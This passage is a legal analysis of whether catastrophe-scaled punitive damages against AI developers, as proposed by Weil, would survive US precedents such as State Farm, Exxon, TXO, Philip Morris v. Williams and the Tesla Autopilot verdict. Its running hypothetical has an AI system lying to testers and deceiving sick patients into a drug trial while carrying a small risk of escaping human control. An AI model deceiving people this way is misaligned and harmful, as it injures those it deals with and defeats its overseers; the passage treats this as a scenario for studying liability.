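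The U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the statistic in a few lines, calling it unrelated to the Campbells' own harm and an attempt to defend a departure from well-established constraints. The Court did not say that the testimony was unreliable or that the figure was too high. Polinsky, the best-known advocate of the multiplier, was among those who had filed briefs urging the justices to reverse, even though this award resembled the multiplier more than any other did.

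The majority's rejection of the Utah statistic seems better read narrowly than as a rule that the chance of escaping liability never justifies a higher ratio. The statistic concerned a nationwide scheme, and most of the evidence about that scheme had nothing to do with the kind of insurance claim at issue in the Campbells' case. The majority had already held that Utah could not punish the company for those other practices, and a multiplier that made up for them would have punished it for them anyway. The broad rule would also be hard to square with the rest of the opinion, in which the majority repeated *Gore*'s exception for injuries that are hard to detect. And it would make *Mathias* partly wrong, although Posner discussed *State Farm* at length and saw no conflict.

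Weil's proposal is stronger than the Utah court's argument in one respect, because the award would punish the conduct that harmed the plaintiffs. The developer's decision to deploy the system both injured the patients and created the risk of catastrophe. His formula also divides a single total among all the expected victims of compensable harm, which reduces the danger of charging the developer twice.

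On the narrow reading, though, the majority still required that punishment be "reasonable and proportionate to the amount of harm to the plaintiff". In the worked example, $80 billion of the $81 billion comes from the risk of extinction, and the patients' injuries determine only how it is divided. Unless a court accepts that the catastrophe counts as potential harm to these plaintiffs, it could reject the award with the same brief reasoning the majority used to reject the Utah statistic.

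### When compensation is already large

The exception for small losses is also a poor fit for most serious near misses. The *State Farm* majority added that the limit may be 1 to 1 when compensation is substantial, as it considered the Campbells' $1 million to be. The 1,000 patients would receive $100 million in compensation between them.

Their lawyers could instead stress each patient's compensation. At $100,000, it is a tenth of what the Campbells received, though twenty times what each guest received in *Mathias*. At the usual contingent fee of 33 to 40 percent, a lawyer would earn at most $40,000 from it, perhaps less than the cost of the expert witnesses in a case about an AI system. Posner's point about financing lawsuits would then justify some punitive damages, but hardly $81 million for each patient, since a much smaller sum would persuade a lawyer to take the case.

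Weil's formula makes this exception even harder to use, because the ratio rises as the loss shrinks. If an AI system with the same catastrophic risks had been caught after swindling one person out of $5,000, the loss would be small, as the exception requires, and a court could consider a high ratio if the conduct was egregious. But with N still at $81 billion and no other compensable harm expected, the ratio would be 16.2 million to 1.

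### The Exxon Valdez and the 1 to 1 rule

In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court did set a fixed ratio for one class of cases. The case arose from an accident of the kind Posner had distinguished from the bedbug infestation. In 1989 the captain of the tanker *Exxon Valdez*, who had a history of alcohol abuse and had been drinking that evening, left the bridge just before a difficult turn. The ship ran onto a reef and spilled 11 million gallons of oil into an Alaskan sound. A jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages, which the appeals court cut to $2.5 billion. By five votes to three, the Supreme Court limited them to $507.5 million, the same amount as the compensatory damages.

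The majority wrote that the problem was "the stark unpredictability of punitive awards", not American juries being out of control. Punitive awards were usually smaller than compensation. In the study of state jury trials it relied on, the median ratio was 0.62 to 1, but a few very large awards pulled the mean up to 2.90, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 13.81. The majority reasoned that a penalty should be predictable enough for even a bad man to see what he risks, and that people who do similar damage should face similar punishment. It doubted that better jury instructions would achieve this, and quoted Posner's observation in *Mathias* that amounts are bound to be arbitrary without guidelines. It rejected a dollar cap because there is no standard injury to attach it to, and chose 1 to 1, somewhat above the median, as a fair upper limit.

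The 1 to 1 limit in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* does not bind a state court hearing a claim against an AI developer. *Exxon* was a maritime case, and maritime law is largely federal judge-made law, so the justices were deciding what the best rule would be. In *Gore* and *State Farm*, they could ask only whether a state's award went beyond what the Constitution permits. Ginsburg (2008), who dissented from the 1 to 1 limit, drew the same contrast with the Court's "recent forays into the domain of state tort law". The majority also confined the rule to cases like Exxon's, in which the defendant was reckless but not malicious, did not act mainly for gain, and caused a large and obvious loss. It acknowledged that courts have thought heavier awards justifiable where a wrong is hard to detect or compensation is too small to encourage a lawsuit.

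Even so, the opinion makes a catastrophe-scaled award harder to defend under the Constitution. The justices restated *State Farm* in firmer terms, as limiting awards to single-digit ratios "in all but the most exceptional of cases". In a footnote they added that, for Exxon, "the constitutional outer limit may well be 1:1". The footnote also weakens the argument that each patient's modest loss justifies a higher ratio. The U.S. Supreme Court explained that when many victims can join in a class action, courts should look at the whole recovery, because the class action already gives the victims a way to sue. If the 1,000 patients could bring a class action, a court might limit punitive damages to $100 million, whereas Weil's formula would require $81 billion.

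Some lawyers expected the maritime rule to spread. A law review note, *Uncharted Waters*, read the decision as a step towards a constitutional bright line, and Kerr (2010), in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker*, reported that lower courts were already citing it as persuasive authority for limiting awards. The Supreme Court has not adopted a constitutional bright line.

The *Exxon* majority's concern about unpredictability applies especially to Weil's formula, since a tenfold disagreement about the chance of extinction changes the award roughly tenfold. Weil answers that errors average out across many cases, but that is little help to a developer that faces only one such verdict and draws the highest figure. The majority did write that wide variation might be acceptable, or even desirable, if judges and juries were working towards a generally accepted level of deterrence and reaching fairly consistent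 results on similar facts. A plaintiff relying on that passage would need evidence that different juries, given the same safety tests and expert testimony, would reach roughly the same estimate of the catastrophe's expected cost.

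## Can a catastrophe that did not happen count as potential harm?

Another way to defend the 810 to 1 award is to count potential harm, which the ratio guidepost allows. Potential harm is harm that the defendant's conduct could have caused but did not. The 810 to 1 ratio counts only the $100 million of injuries that the patients suffered. If a court added the $81 billion expected cost of the two catastrophes, the ratio would fall to just under 1 to 1. If it instead added their full cost, without discounting for their low probability, the award would be about a millionth of the harm.

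The Supreme Court relied on potential harm to uphold the punitive award in *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993). In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), it limited the potential harm that counts in judging an award's size to harm the plaintiff could have suffered.

### The royalty scheme in *TXO*

TXO, a large oil and gas company, had contracted to pay royalties to Alliance Resources, Tug Fork Land Company and others with rights in a tract of land. It committed slander of title by attacking their title to the tract to bargain the royalties down or win all of them in court. The scheme failed, and a West Virginia jury found that the victims had lost $19,000 and awarded them $10 million in punitive damages.

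In dissent, O'Connor (1993) called the award monstrous. It was more than 20 times any earlier punitive award in West Virginia and ten times the largest any appeals court had upheld for slander of title. The state's highest court had affirmed it after observing that TXO had been "really mean" rather than "really stupid".

The plurality considered what the scheme would have cost its victims if it had worked. The victims' lawyers put the lost royalties at between $5 million and $8.3 million. Without relying on that estimate, the plurality wrote that the award would be tolerable even if the potential loss was closer to $4 million, $2 million or $1 million. The punitive damages were at most twice the potential harm on the lawyers' figures, and ten times the potential harm on the plurality's lowest figure. Justice Kennedy, who also voted to uphold the award, found the case close and relied mainly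 on the company's intentional malice.

O'Connor accepted that punitive damages may, "in the abstract", reflect harm that the victim escaped. She cited *Benson v. Frederick*, a 1766 English case in which the defendant had ordered two drummers to flog the plaintiff. The plaintiff had not suffered much, but the judges let a large award stand because the drummers' leniency, not the defendant's, had spared him.

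O'Connor objected to using the theory in this case. No witness had given the jury a figure for the lost royalties, and the judge had not told jurors that they could consider potential harm. The victims' lawyers had talked about TXO's wealth instead, and produced their estimate only after the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. The West Virginia court had mentioned potential harm only once, in referring to the damage TXO might do to other victims. O'Connor replied that almost any tort can cause millions of dollars of harm if someone commits it against enough people.

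Weil's scheme would address her complaint about evidence, because the jury would hear expert estimates of the potential harm before setting the award. Her reply about other victims is harder for him to answer, because almost none of the people who would die in the catastrophes he describes would be parties to the lawsuit.

### Harm "likely to result"

Three years later, in *Gore*, a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court adopted the *TXO* approach. It said courts should ask whether a punitive award bears a reasonable relationship to "the harm likely to result" from the defendant's conduct, as well as to the harm that occurred. The majority wrote that the ratio in *TXO*, measured this way, was not more than 10 to 1.

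This makes *TXO* much less useful as a precedent for extreme ratios. Justice Scalia had warned that courts might dismiss any future challenge by saying that the award was no worse than the one in *TXO*. The *Gore* majority answered in a footnote that the 500 to 1 award against BMW was significantly worse, even though the ratio in *TXO* was 526 to 1, because BMW had not threatened anybody with a larger loss. A patient's lawyer defending an 810 to 1 award therefore cannot rely on the ratio in *TXO* alone and has to show comparable potential harm.

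South Carolina's courts have used potential harm in two cases that resemble near misses. In *Mitchell v. Fortis Insurance*, an insurer acted in bad faith by cancelling the health insurance of a teenager with HIV. The jury awarded $150,000 in actual and $15 million in punitive damages. According to Horvitz & Levy, an appellate law firm, the state supreme court cut the punitive award to $10 million but accepted a ratio of 67 to 1 because of the harm the plaintiff could have suffered. For $10 million to be nine times the harm, actual and potential harm would have to total about $1.1 million. That seems plausible for someone who needs lifelong treatment and has lost the insurance to pay for it.

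The other case is closer to an AI accident, since the defendant did not intend the harm and the worst outcome was improbable. A needle in a Target parking lot pricked Denise Garrison, who did not catch a disease from it. According to Justia's *Garrison v. Target Corporation*, the jury found Target negligent and awarded her $100,000 in compensation and $4.51 million in punitive damages, a ratio of 45 to 1. Insurance Journal's *Carolina Supreme Court Limits Damages from Needle Stick in Target Parking Lot* (2022) reported that the state supreme court told the trial judge to review the punitive award again and to consider potential as well as actual harm. In both cases, though, what caused the plaintiff's smaller injury could also have caused the larger one, as when the needle that pricked Garrison could have infected her. Deceiving a patient into a drug trial could not, by itself, have caused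 human extinction.

### Whose potential harm counts

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) arose from the death of Jesse Williams, who had smoked Marlboros heavily, partly because he thought it was safe. An Oregon jury found that Philip Morris had knowingly deceived him. It awarded his widow $821,000 in compensation for the deceit and $79.5 million in punitive damages, a ratio of nearly 100 to 1. Her lawyer had asked the jurors to think about how many other Jesse Williamses there had been in Oregon over the past 40 years, and told them that cigarettes would kill ten smokers in every hundred and that Marlboro had a third of the market. The judge refused Philip Morris's request to tell the jury not to punish the company for injuring other people, who could bring their own lawsuits.

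The Supreme Court held, five to four, that due process forbids a state to use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. The majority reasoned that a company cannot defend itself against the claims of absent victims, for instance by showing that a particular smoker knew the danger, and that jurors would have to guess how many victims there were and how badly each was hurt. It also found no authority for such punishment. The Court sent the case back to Oregon without deciding whether $79.5 million was too much.

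The majority also settled that the potential harm relevant to the ratio is "harm potentially caused the plaintiff". The remark in *Gore* that BMW had not threatened "any other BMW purchaser" had suggested that a threat to other buyers might count, but the U.S. Supreme Court now explained that *Gore* had left the point open. It cited *TXO* as an example, since the people who stood to lose their royalties were the ones who sued. A jury may still treat danger to the public as evidence of how blameworthy the conduct was, under the reprehensibility guidepost.

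Justice Stevens, who had written *Gore*, dissented. He regarded punitive damages as a sanction for the public harm that a defendant "has caused or threatened", much like a criminal fine. He wrote that a murderer whose bomb also injures dozens of bystanders deserves a heavier punishment, and he thought the same was true of a company that deceived thousands of smokers. If his view had won a fifth vote, lawyers for the patients could have argued that the damages should reflect the danger to all 8 billion people.

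### The ratio for the 1,000 patients

Under *Williams*, a court that counts potential harm in the clinical-trial example may count only the 1,000 patients' own potential losses. Each patient had a one-in-a-million chance of dying in an extinction. At $10 million per life, that risk is worth $10. The smaller catastrophe adds about 13 cents, because it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening and would have killed one person in 8,000. Each patient's potential loss, discounted by its probability, is therefore about $10.13, compared with actual injuries of $100,000.

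A court that ignored the probabilities would instead count the full $10 million value of a death for each patient. The patients' potential harm would then total $10 billion, and the $81 billion award would be about eight times that amount.

| Harm the court counts | Total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' actual injuries | $100 million | 810 to 1 |
| Injuries plus the patients' own catastrophe risk, discounted | $100.01 million | 810 to 1 |
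| Injuries plus the patients' own deaths, undiscounted | $10.1 billion | 8 to 1 |
| Injuries plus everyone's catastrophe risk, discounted | $81.1 billion | 1 to 1 |

The bottom row fits Weil's theory best, but *Williams* excludes it. The patients' combined share of the $81 billion is only about $10,000, and the rest is for endangering other people.

The 8 to 1 ratio falls within the single-digit range largely by accident. If the chance of extinction had been 1 in 100,000, the ratio would be 79 to 1. If the system had injured 100 patients instead of 1,000 while creating the same danger to the world, the ratio would be 80 to 1. An award for the same risk would therefore look more excessive if the system injured fewer people. At 9 to 1, the undiscounted method would allow punitive damages of about $91 billion whether the chance of extinction was one in a million or one in a trillion.

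### Should a court discount for probability?

*TXO* gives the patients some support for leaving the probabilities out. The plurality considered the loss that would have followed "had petitioner succeeded in its illicit scheme", and the passage that *Gore* quotes does not explicitly discount that loss for the chance that the scheme would fail. The patients' lawyers could likewise argue that all of their clients might have died if the system had escaped human control.

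But TXO was trying to cause the loss, and a company that sets out to take someone's royalties is in a poor position to argue that the danger was remote. A court could also have discounted for probability and still approved the award in *TXO*. If the victims stood to lose $5 million and the scheme had a 1 in 5 chance of working, their expected loss was $1 million, the lowest figure that the plurality considered. For a one-in-a-million death, the same discount would bring the ratio back to 810 to 1.

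The purpose of the larger award in *TXO* also fits an AI accident badly. Geistfeld (2005), in *Constitutional Tort Reform*, reads the decision as protecting the individual plaintiff's rights. He argues that a single-digit multiple is normally enough to stop a defendant from violating those rights again, but that where the potential loss is large, the award must be big enough to remove the benefit the defendant expected. Nine times $19,000 is $171,000, which would hardly discourage a company from trying to win millions in royalties. The company in *TXO* would have gained what its victims would have lost, whereas nobody gains from human extinction. An AI developer that takes too little care may save money or launch earlier, but those benefits have no particular relation to the value of a patient's life.

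The word "likely" in *Gore* also weighs against the undiscounted method. A court might treat it as a threshold, counting probable harms in full and improbable ones not at all, or it might weight each harm by its probability. The ratio in the clinical-trial example is about 810 to 1 under either reading. *Garrison* suggests that some judges will read "likely" loosely, since an infection from a discarded needle is possible but not probable, but counting a one-in-a-million catastrophe would require a much looser reading.

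If courts counted every possible death in full, the ratio would restrain very few punitive awards, because so many careless acts could kill someone. Suppose a careless driver bumps another car and does $2,000 of damage, but the collision could have killed the other driver at a slightly different angle. If the court valued that death at $10 million, a $90 million punitive award would be nine times the potential harm, which is still a single-digit ratio.

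Dividing Weil's award by undiscounted harm is also inconsistent. The $81 billion is an expected cost, so a court that compared it with the full cost of the patients' deaths would account for probability in one number but not the other. A defender could reply that the numbers serve different purposes, since the award prices the risk and the ratio checks the award against what each plaintiff had at stake. That reply is coherent, but under it the careless driver would still owe $90 million.

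The patients would have a better claim to potential harm if they relied on the drug's danger instead of the catastrophe. They suffered severe side effects, and some might have died in the trial itself. Suppose the drug had a 1 in 10 chance of killing each of them. Discounted by that probability, the potential harm would be $1 million per patient, and the ratio would fall from 810 to 1 to about 74 to 1. If a court counted the death in full, the ratio would be 8 to 1, the same as for a death in a global catastrophe, because a patient can die only once. The catastrophe therefore adds almost nothing to the denominator beyond what a dangerous drug would add, and a court would accept the drug's danger as potential harm far more readily. On the discounted figures, a 9 to 1 limit would allow about $9.9 million per patient, which is a large award for a $100,000 injury but less than an eighth of what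 Weil's formula requires.

### Risk to strangers when no stranger was hurt

Even an 8 to 1 ratio would not satisfy *Williams*, because its main holding limits what a jury may punish, regardless of the ratio. Jurors who followed Weil's formula would start from the deaths of 8 billion people, only 1,000 of whom were in court.

Weil's defenders could try to distinguish the case. Philip Morris risked punishment for injuries it had allegedly inflicted on other smokers, whereas the AI developer has injured no one outside the lawsuit. The developer would also have less need for defences specific to each victim. Whether a smoker could recover damages depended on what that person knew and believed, but such details would not matter for a catastrophe that kills everyone, and the developer could contest its probability and cost at trial. Finally, other smokers could bring their own lawsuits, so Philip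 Morris might pay twice for the same harm, whereas no one could sue after an extinction.

The last point is strong, and the *Williams* majority had no reason to consider it. But the majority's concern about speculation applies at least as strongly to an AI case, in which jurors would be estimating deaths that never happened. When the majority defined potential harm, it also made no exception for harm that nobody could sue over. And it would be strange if a state could not punish a company directly for killing strangers to the lawsuit, but could punish it directly for exposing them to a one-in-a-million risk. A lower court would probably conclude that the rule against punishing a company directly for those deaths also covers the risk.

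Geistfeld suggested that an award to one customer could reflect how the company treated all its customers, because a manufacturer of a mass-market product owes a duty to each customer but makes its safety decisions for all of them at once. *Williams*, decided two years later, makes this argument harder to use. Even without *Williams*, the argument covers similarly situated customers, such as other patients in the trial, more easily than the world's population.

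### Punishing risk alone

Weil concedes that he has no precedent for basing punitive damages on a risk that never materialised. The justices in *TXO* did consider a potential loss, but they used it to check an award that the jury had reached without it. Weil would have the jury calculate the award from the risk itself. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he says this asks a lot of judges, though he thinks they have the power to do it.

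Criminal law punishes people for creating danger, through offences such as attempted murder and reckless endangerment. *Clearing the Smoke from Philip Morris v. Williams* (Colby 2008) explains why that comparison may hurt Weil's case. Colby thinks the majority in *Williams* reached the correct result through inadequate reasoning. He argues that punitive damages historically punished a private wrong to the plaintiff, as a kind of legalised revenge. Punishing wrongs to the public belongs to criminal law, which gives defendants protections such as proof beyond a reasonable doubt and the ban on double jeopardy. A state that punishes public wrongs through a civil lawsuit avoids those protections.

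Colby's example is a 2002 case in which a jury awarded a California smoker with lung cancer $850,000 in compensation and $28 billion in punitive damages. Colby thinks no rational system could impose that penalty for harming one person, though it was not necessarily unreasonable as punishment for harming millions. The award in the clinical-trial example is nearly three times as large, and almost all of it concerns people other than the patients.

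Colby nonetheless argues that *Williams* does not stop states from creating a separate kind of damages, above compensation, that makes companies bear the full cost of their conduct without punishing them. Weil's award would fit that description fairly well, since he wants it to apply without proof of blame and bases it on an estimate of cost. Zubrzycki describes a related proposal by Sharkey for "societal damages", which would compensate society for harm to people beyond the plaintiff. But Colby is responding to a concern about companies that cause widespread harm and profit from it, and Sharkey's proposal also concerns harm that someone has suffered. Applying either idea to a catastrophe that did not happen would be a further step, and judges might still treat an $81 billion payment as punishment whatever the state called it.

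Zipursky (2012), in *Palsgraf, Punitive Damages, and Preemption*, argues that traditional punitive damages follow the principle of *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), that a plaintiff must show a wrong to herself. In that case, railway guards helped a passenger onto a moving train and he dropped a package of explosives. The blast knocked over some scales, which injured Helen Palsgraf farther down the platform. New York's highest court rejected her claim because carelessness towards the passenger was not enough. On his account, punitive damages allow a person who has suffered a wilful wrong to take more than compensation from the wrongdoer, and the amount is tied to the plaintiff's injury. That tie is one reason the law has tolerated such wide discretion for juries.

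Many states now also use punitive damages as a public sanction for breaking rules. When they do, Zipursky thinks the Constitution requires better notice, clearer guidance for jurors and a defined range of penalties. He describes one approach in which judges examine the evidence, the lawyers' story and the jury's instructions, and ask whether the award could plausibly be redress for the plaintiff's own injury. An $81 million award calculated from the risk of human extinction would almost certainly fail that test if the patient's own injury was $100,000. Zipursky's objection is less absolute than Colby's because he does not rule out a more public form of tort law. On his account, a state might be able to make a developer pay for endangering the public, but not through the loose procedures it uses for private claims.

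## Can a developer's recklessness justify a large multiple?

Even if the catastrophe adds almost nothing to the harm a court counts, the patients' lawyers could argue that the developer behaved badly enough to deserve an exceptional award. Reprehensibility is the most important guidepost, and a company that released a system it knew might escape human control would look very blameworthy. But the precedents suggest that recklessness alone would support a ratio much closer to 9 to 1 than to 810 to 1. Weil would also impose the award on developers who were not reckless, and a court would find little to blame in their conduct.

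### The five factors in a near miss

In *State Farm*, the Court told judges to weigh five factors. It added that one factor may not be enough to sustain an award, and that an award is suspect if none of them supports it. They would apply to the clinical-trial example as follows:

- **Physical harm:** The patients suffered severe side effects, so this factor favours them. It would favour the developer if the system had only swindled people out of money.
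- **Disregard for health or safety:** A developer that saw its system deceive testers and released it unchanged would have shown such disregard. One whose careful tests found nothing probably would not.
- **Financially vulnerable victims:** Illness alone does not count, but some patients may have joined the trial because they could not afford other treatment.
- **Repetition:** The system deceived many people, but the developer may have made only one decision to deploy it. Earlier incidents of the same kind would strengthen the patients' case.
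- **Malice or deceit:** The system lied to the patients, but the developer did not. A court could treat the developer like an employer who answers for an employee's wrongs, though Ramakrishnan expects many courts to find that too large a change in the law.

Physical harm is the only factor that clearly favours the patients regardless of what the developer knew. Most of the other factors depend on what its managers had learned before the release.

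In the cases with the highest ratios, the defendants acted deliberately. TXO set out to take other people's royalties, the Motel 6 knowingly rented out infested rooms, and Philip Morris knowingly deceived smokers. The award against Philip Morris in *Williams*, at nearly 100 to 1, eventually survived. The Oregon Supreme Court upheld it again in 2008 on a state-law ground, and the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the company's next appeal without ruling on the amount. Even that ratio is about an eighth of 810 to 1, and the award followed decades of deceit about a product that kills many of its users.

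A reckless AI developer that owes $100 million in compensation looks more like Exxon, which the Supreme Court treated as reckless but not malicious. The Court limited Exxon's punitive damages to the amount of compensation, a ratio of 1 to 1. The patients could answer that their developer cut its testing short to beat a competitor, and that the limit in *Exxon* does not cover defendants who acted mainly for gain. That might justify a ratio above 1 to 1, but nothing in *Exxon* supports a ratio in the hundreds.

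### Danger to the public as a reason for blame

Under *Williams*, jurors may not punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit, but they may consider the danger to those people when judging how blameworthy the defendant's conduct was. This helps the patients, because releasing a system that endangers everyone is more blameworthy than releasing one that endangers only its users.

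The distinction between considering harm to strangers and punishing a defendant for it is hard to maintain in practice. Justice Stevens argued in his dissent that jurors who increase an award because the conduct injured strangers are punishing the defendant for those injuries. The majority required state courts to protect defendants where there is a significant risk that jurors will confuse the two, but left states some freedom in how to do so. A judge can explain the difference to jurors, but they usually return a single figure without reasons, so an appeals court can seldom tell whether they followed the instruction.

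Weil's formula would hurt the patients' case by making the jury's reasoning visible. If the world had 4 billion people instead of 8 billion, the expected cost of extinction in the worked example would fall from $80 billion to $40 billion, and the ratio would drop from 810 to 1 to 410 to 1. Few people would think the developer only half as blameworthy for gambling with 4 billion lives. A court could easily see that an award tied to the number of people at risk is a price for that risk.

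The patients' lawyers could drop the formula and mention extinction only to show how badly the developer behaved. That would be safer under *Williams*, but then they could not justify asking for $81 billion instead of, say, $900 million, which is nine times the compensation.

### The malice-or-recklessness threshold

State law usually requires proof that a defendant deserves punitive damages before a court considers their size. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, allows them for conduct that is outrageous because of an "evil motive" or "reckless indifference to the rights of others". According to a treatise that Ramakrishnan cites, the modern standard includes consciously disregarding a known and substantial risk. Weil told Filan that judges decide whether punitive damages are available and juries calculate the amount.

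Some states set a stricter standard. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and its courts compare the level of negligence required to that for criminal manslaughter, according to a brief supporting Tesla from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group.

It is unclear whether a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is a "substantial" risk. The developer would argue that it is too improbable to be substantial. The patients would reply that the expected number of deaths among 8 billion people is 8,000, and that a risk can be substantial because of the severity of the harm as well as its probability. The reply makes sense, but courts usually apply the standard to dangers such as defective cars and toxic chemicals, where people have already been hurt and the probability is much easier to estimate.

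The patients might avoid that argument. If the developer knew that its system had lied to testers and still let it recruit sick people, the developer was reckless about the patients' own safety, whatever the risk of extinction. That would probably be enough to meet the threshold. But the patients would have proved recklessness only about their own $100 million of injuries, while $80 billion of the award comes from the extinction risk.

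### Why Weil would drop the threshold

Weil would let courts award punitive damages for uninsurable risk after ordinary negligence, or without negligence under strict liability. He argues that deterrence depends on what developers expect to pay, not on whether they deserve to pay it. He notes that economists of law have long complained that requiring malice or recklessness serves deterrence poorly.

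He told Filan that if a developer thinks releasing a system now carries a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, he wants it to consider waiting six months for better tools to examine how the system works. He wants developers to be as cautious as if they owned the world and stood to lose all its value. In the worked example, waiting would prevent $40 billion in expected harm if it halved the extinction risk. A developer that had to pay for the whole risk would wait unless the delay cost it more than that.

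The developer in this example may have done nothing that a jury would call careless. It could have followed every established safety practice and still, by Weil's reasoning, have released the system too soon. He adds that negligence law requires only well-established practices, so strict liability gives developers a stronger reason to look for new ones.

### Less blame, smaller awards

Dropping the recklessness requirement would let more plaintiffs seek a catastrophe-scaled award, but without proof of recklessness they would lack the blame needed to defend its size. Suppose two developers' systems each injure 1,000 patients. One developer used every known safeguard and accepted a remaining one-in-a-million risk of extinction. The other estimated the same risk but skipped a cheap safeguard to meet a launch date.

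Under Weil's formula, each developer owes $81 billion. A court applying the reprehensibility guidepost would treat them differently. It might allow no punitive damages against the careful developer and $900 million, the top of the single-digit range, against the reckless one, which is about 1 percent of what the formula requires.

A state court cannot solve this problem by changing its own tort law, because the guideposts come from the federal Constitution. Under *State Farm*, courts should presume that compensation has made the plaintiff whole, and allow punishment only where the defendant's conduct is reprehensible enough to need a further sanction. If a state abolished the recklessness requirement, a court reviewing the amount would therefore still face much the same question. Weil could point out that the Supreme Court accepts deterrence as a legitimate purpose of punitive damages, but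 the Court has never upheld a very high ratio on that ground alone against a defendant who had done nothing blameworthy.

Requiring recklessness limits punitive damages to developers who knew of a danger and ignored it, so a developer could create a large risk in good faith and pay only for the injuries that happened. Even a reckless developer would pay less than the full cost of the risk if courts limited punitive damages to a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages.

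Ramakrishnan doubts that the careful developer would look so innocent. In a July 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, Weil argues that a developer cannot be liable in negligence for harmful behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, because there is no reasonable precaution the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the system at all can be careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

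Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that defended releasing a dangerous system by saying it could not reduce the risk "would invite a punitive damages award". He found no case in which an AI developer had tried this defence against a claim over dangerously misaligned behaviour. Developers facing such claims argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

If Ramakrishnan is right, the threshold would exclude fewer developers than Weil fears, since a company that knows about a serious risk and cannot remove it may be reckless to go ahead. But he is referring to a substantial risk of harmful behaviour. A jury might well condemn a company that accepted a 1 in 100 chance of mass deaths, yet hesitate to condemn one that accepted a 1 in a million chance, a figure that a careful company could publish as evidence that its system is safe.

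### Punitive damages and the incentive not to look

A threshold based on knowledge can discourage developers from learning about dangers. Testing may help a developer show that it took care, but Ramakrishnan points out that the records also help plaintiffs show that the developer knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages as well as compensation. A company that cared only about money might skip a test or decline to investigate a worrying result.

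Makers of toxic chemicals and other dangerous products have faced the same temptation, but regulators often require them to test and disclose. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI, because no comparable regulator oversees its development and the public depends heavily on developers to discover the risks. This is one reason he wants AI to be regulated before release.

He argues that switching to strict liability would solve only part of the problem, because evidence of blame would still make punitive damages available and might lead juries to award more for pain and suffering. Strict liability could also make developers more reluctant to keep evidence of what their systems do. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, the victims of a later cyberattack may be unable to prove that the attackers used it, whereas a developer that runs the model on its own servers can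 keep logs. Strict liability does nothing to offset the advantage of leaving no evidence, while under negligence, choosing the riskier release without a good reason could itself make the developer liable.

Weil's full proposal goes further than ordinary strict liability by making the developer owe the catastrophe-scaled award even if it wasn't at fault. A developer could therefore no longer escape punitive damages entirely by hiding what it knew. But the amount would still depend on what it knew or should have known. In the worked example, a test result that raised a reasonable estimate of extinction risk from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 would raise the award from $81 billion to $801 billion. If the developer never ran the test, jurors could base the award on what it should have known, but they would have to guess what the test would have shown. The proposal therefore reduces the incentive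 to avoid testing but doesn't eliminate it.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A lawsuit over Tesla's Autopilot, which helps drivers steer, brake and keep their distance, shows how courts handle these questions for a simpler technology. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

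*Tesla To Face Punitive Damages Claim At Trial Over Fla. Crash* (Bolado, 2025) reported that the trial judge found enough evidence that Tesla knew of Autopilot's dangers to let a jury consider punitive damages. In August 2025 the jury held McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.57 million. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that $19.5 million of this was for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, 4.7 times its share of the compensation.

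The trial judge upheld the judgment in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief in July asking the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

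Tesla's supporters make several arguments that an AI developer could reuse. The Washington Legal Foundation describes an "inherent tension" between punitive damages, which require serious fault, and strict liability, which requires none. It says the plaintiffs tried the case only on strict-liability theories and the jury made no specific findings about Tesla's moral blame. It also argues that punitive damages are improper where a manufacturer met industry standards, took steps to reduce the danger, or sold a product that someone else misused.

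An AI developer could use the first two arguments effectively, since it would usually have safety tests to point to and the industry largely sets its own standards. The misuse argument would help the developer much less in the clinical-trial example, because the system deceived the patients on its own and there was no one like the reckless driver to blame.

*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other business groups, argues that none of the reprehensibility factors counts against Tesla. It says that the company tried to improve safety, exploited no financially vulnerable victim, did not repeat any prohibited conduct and deceived nobody. However, Electrek reports that in October 2025 the judge sanctioned Tesla for violations described as "willful" and "deliberate". The company had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist,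 but an independent researcher recovered it. Concealment during a lawsuit may carry limited weight under *State Farm* because it did not cause the crash, but it is an example of the incentive that worries Ramakrishnan.

The two sides also disagree about the ratio. Florida normally caps punitive damages at three times compensation, or $127.7 million if the court counts only Tesla's share. The trial judge instead counted the full compensation of about $129 million, including McGee's share, which makes the ratio about 1.6 to 1. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that due process allows no more than 1 to 1, or $42.57 million.

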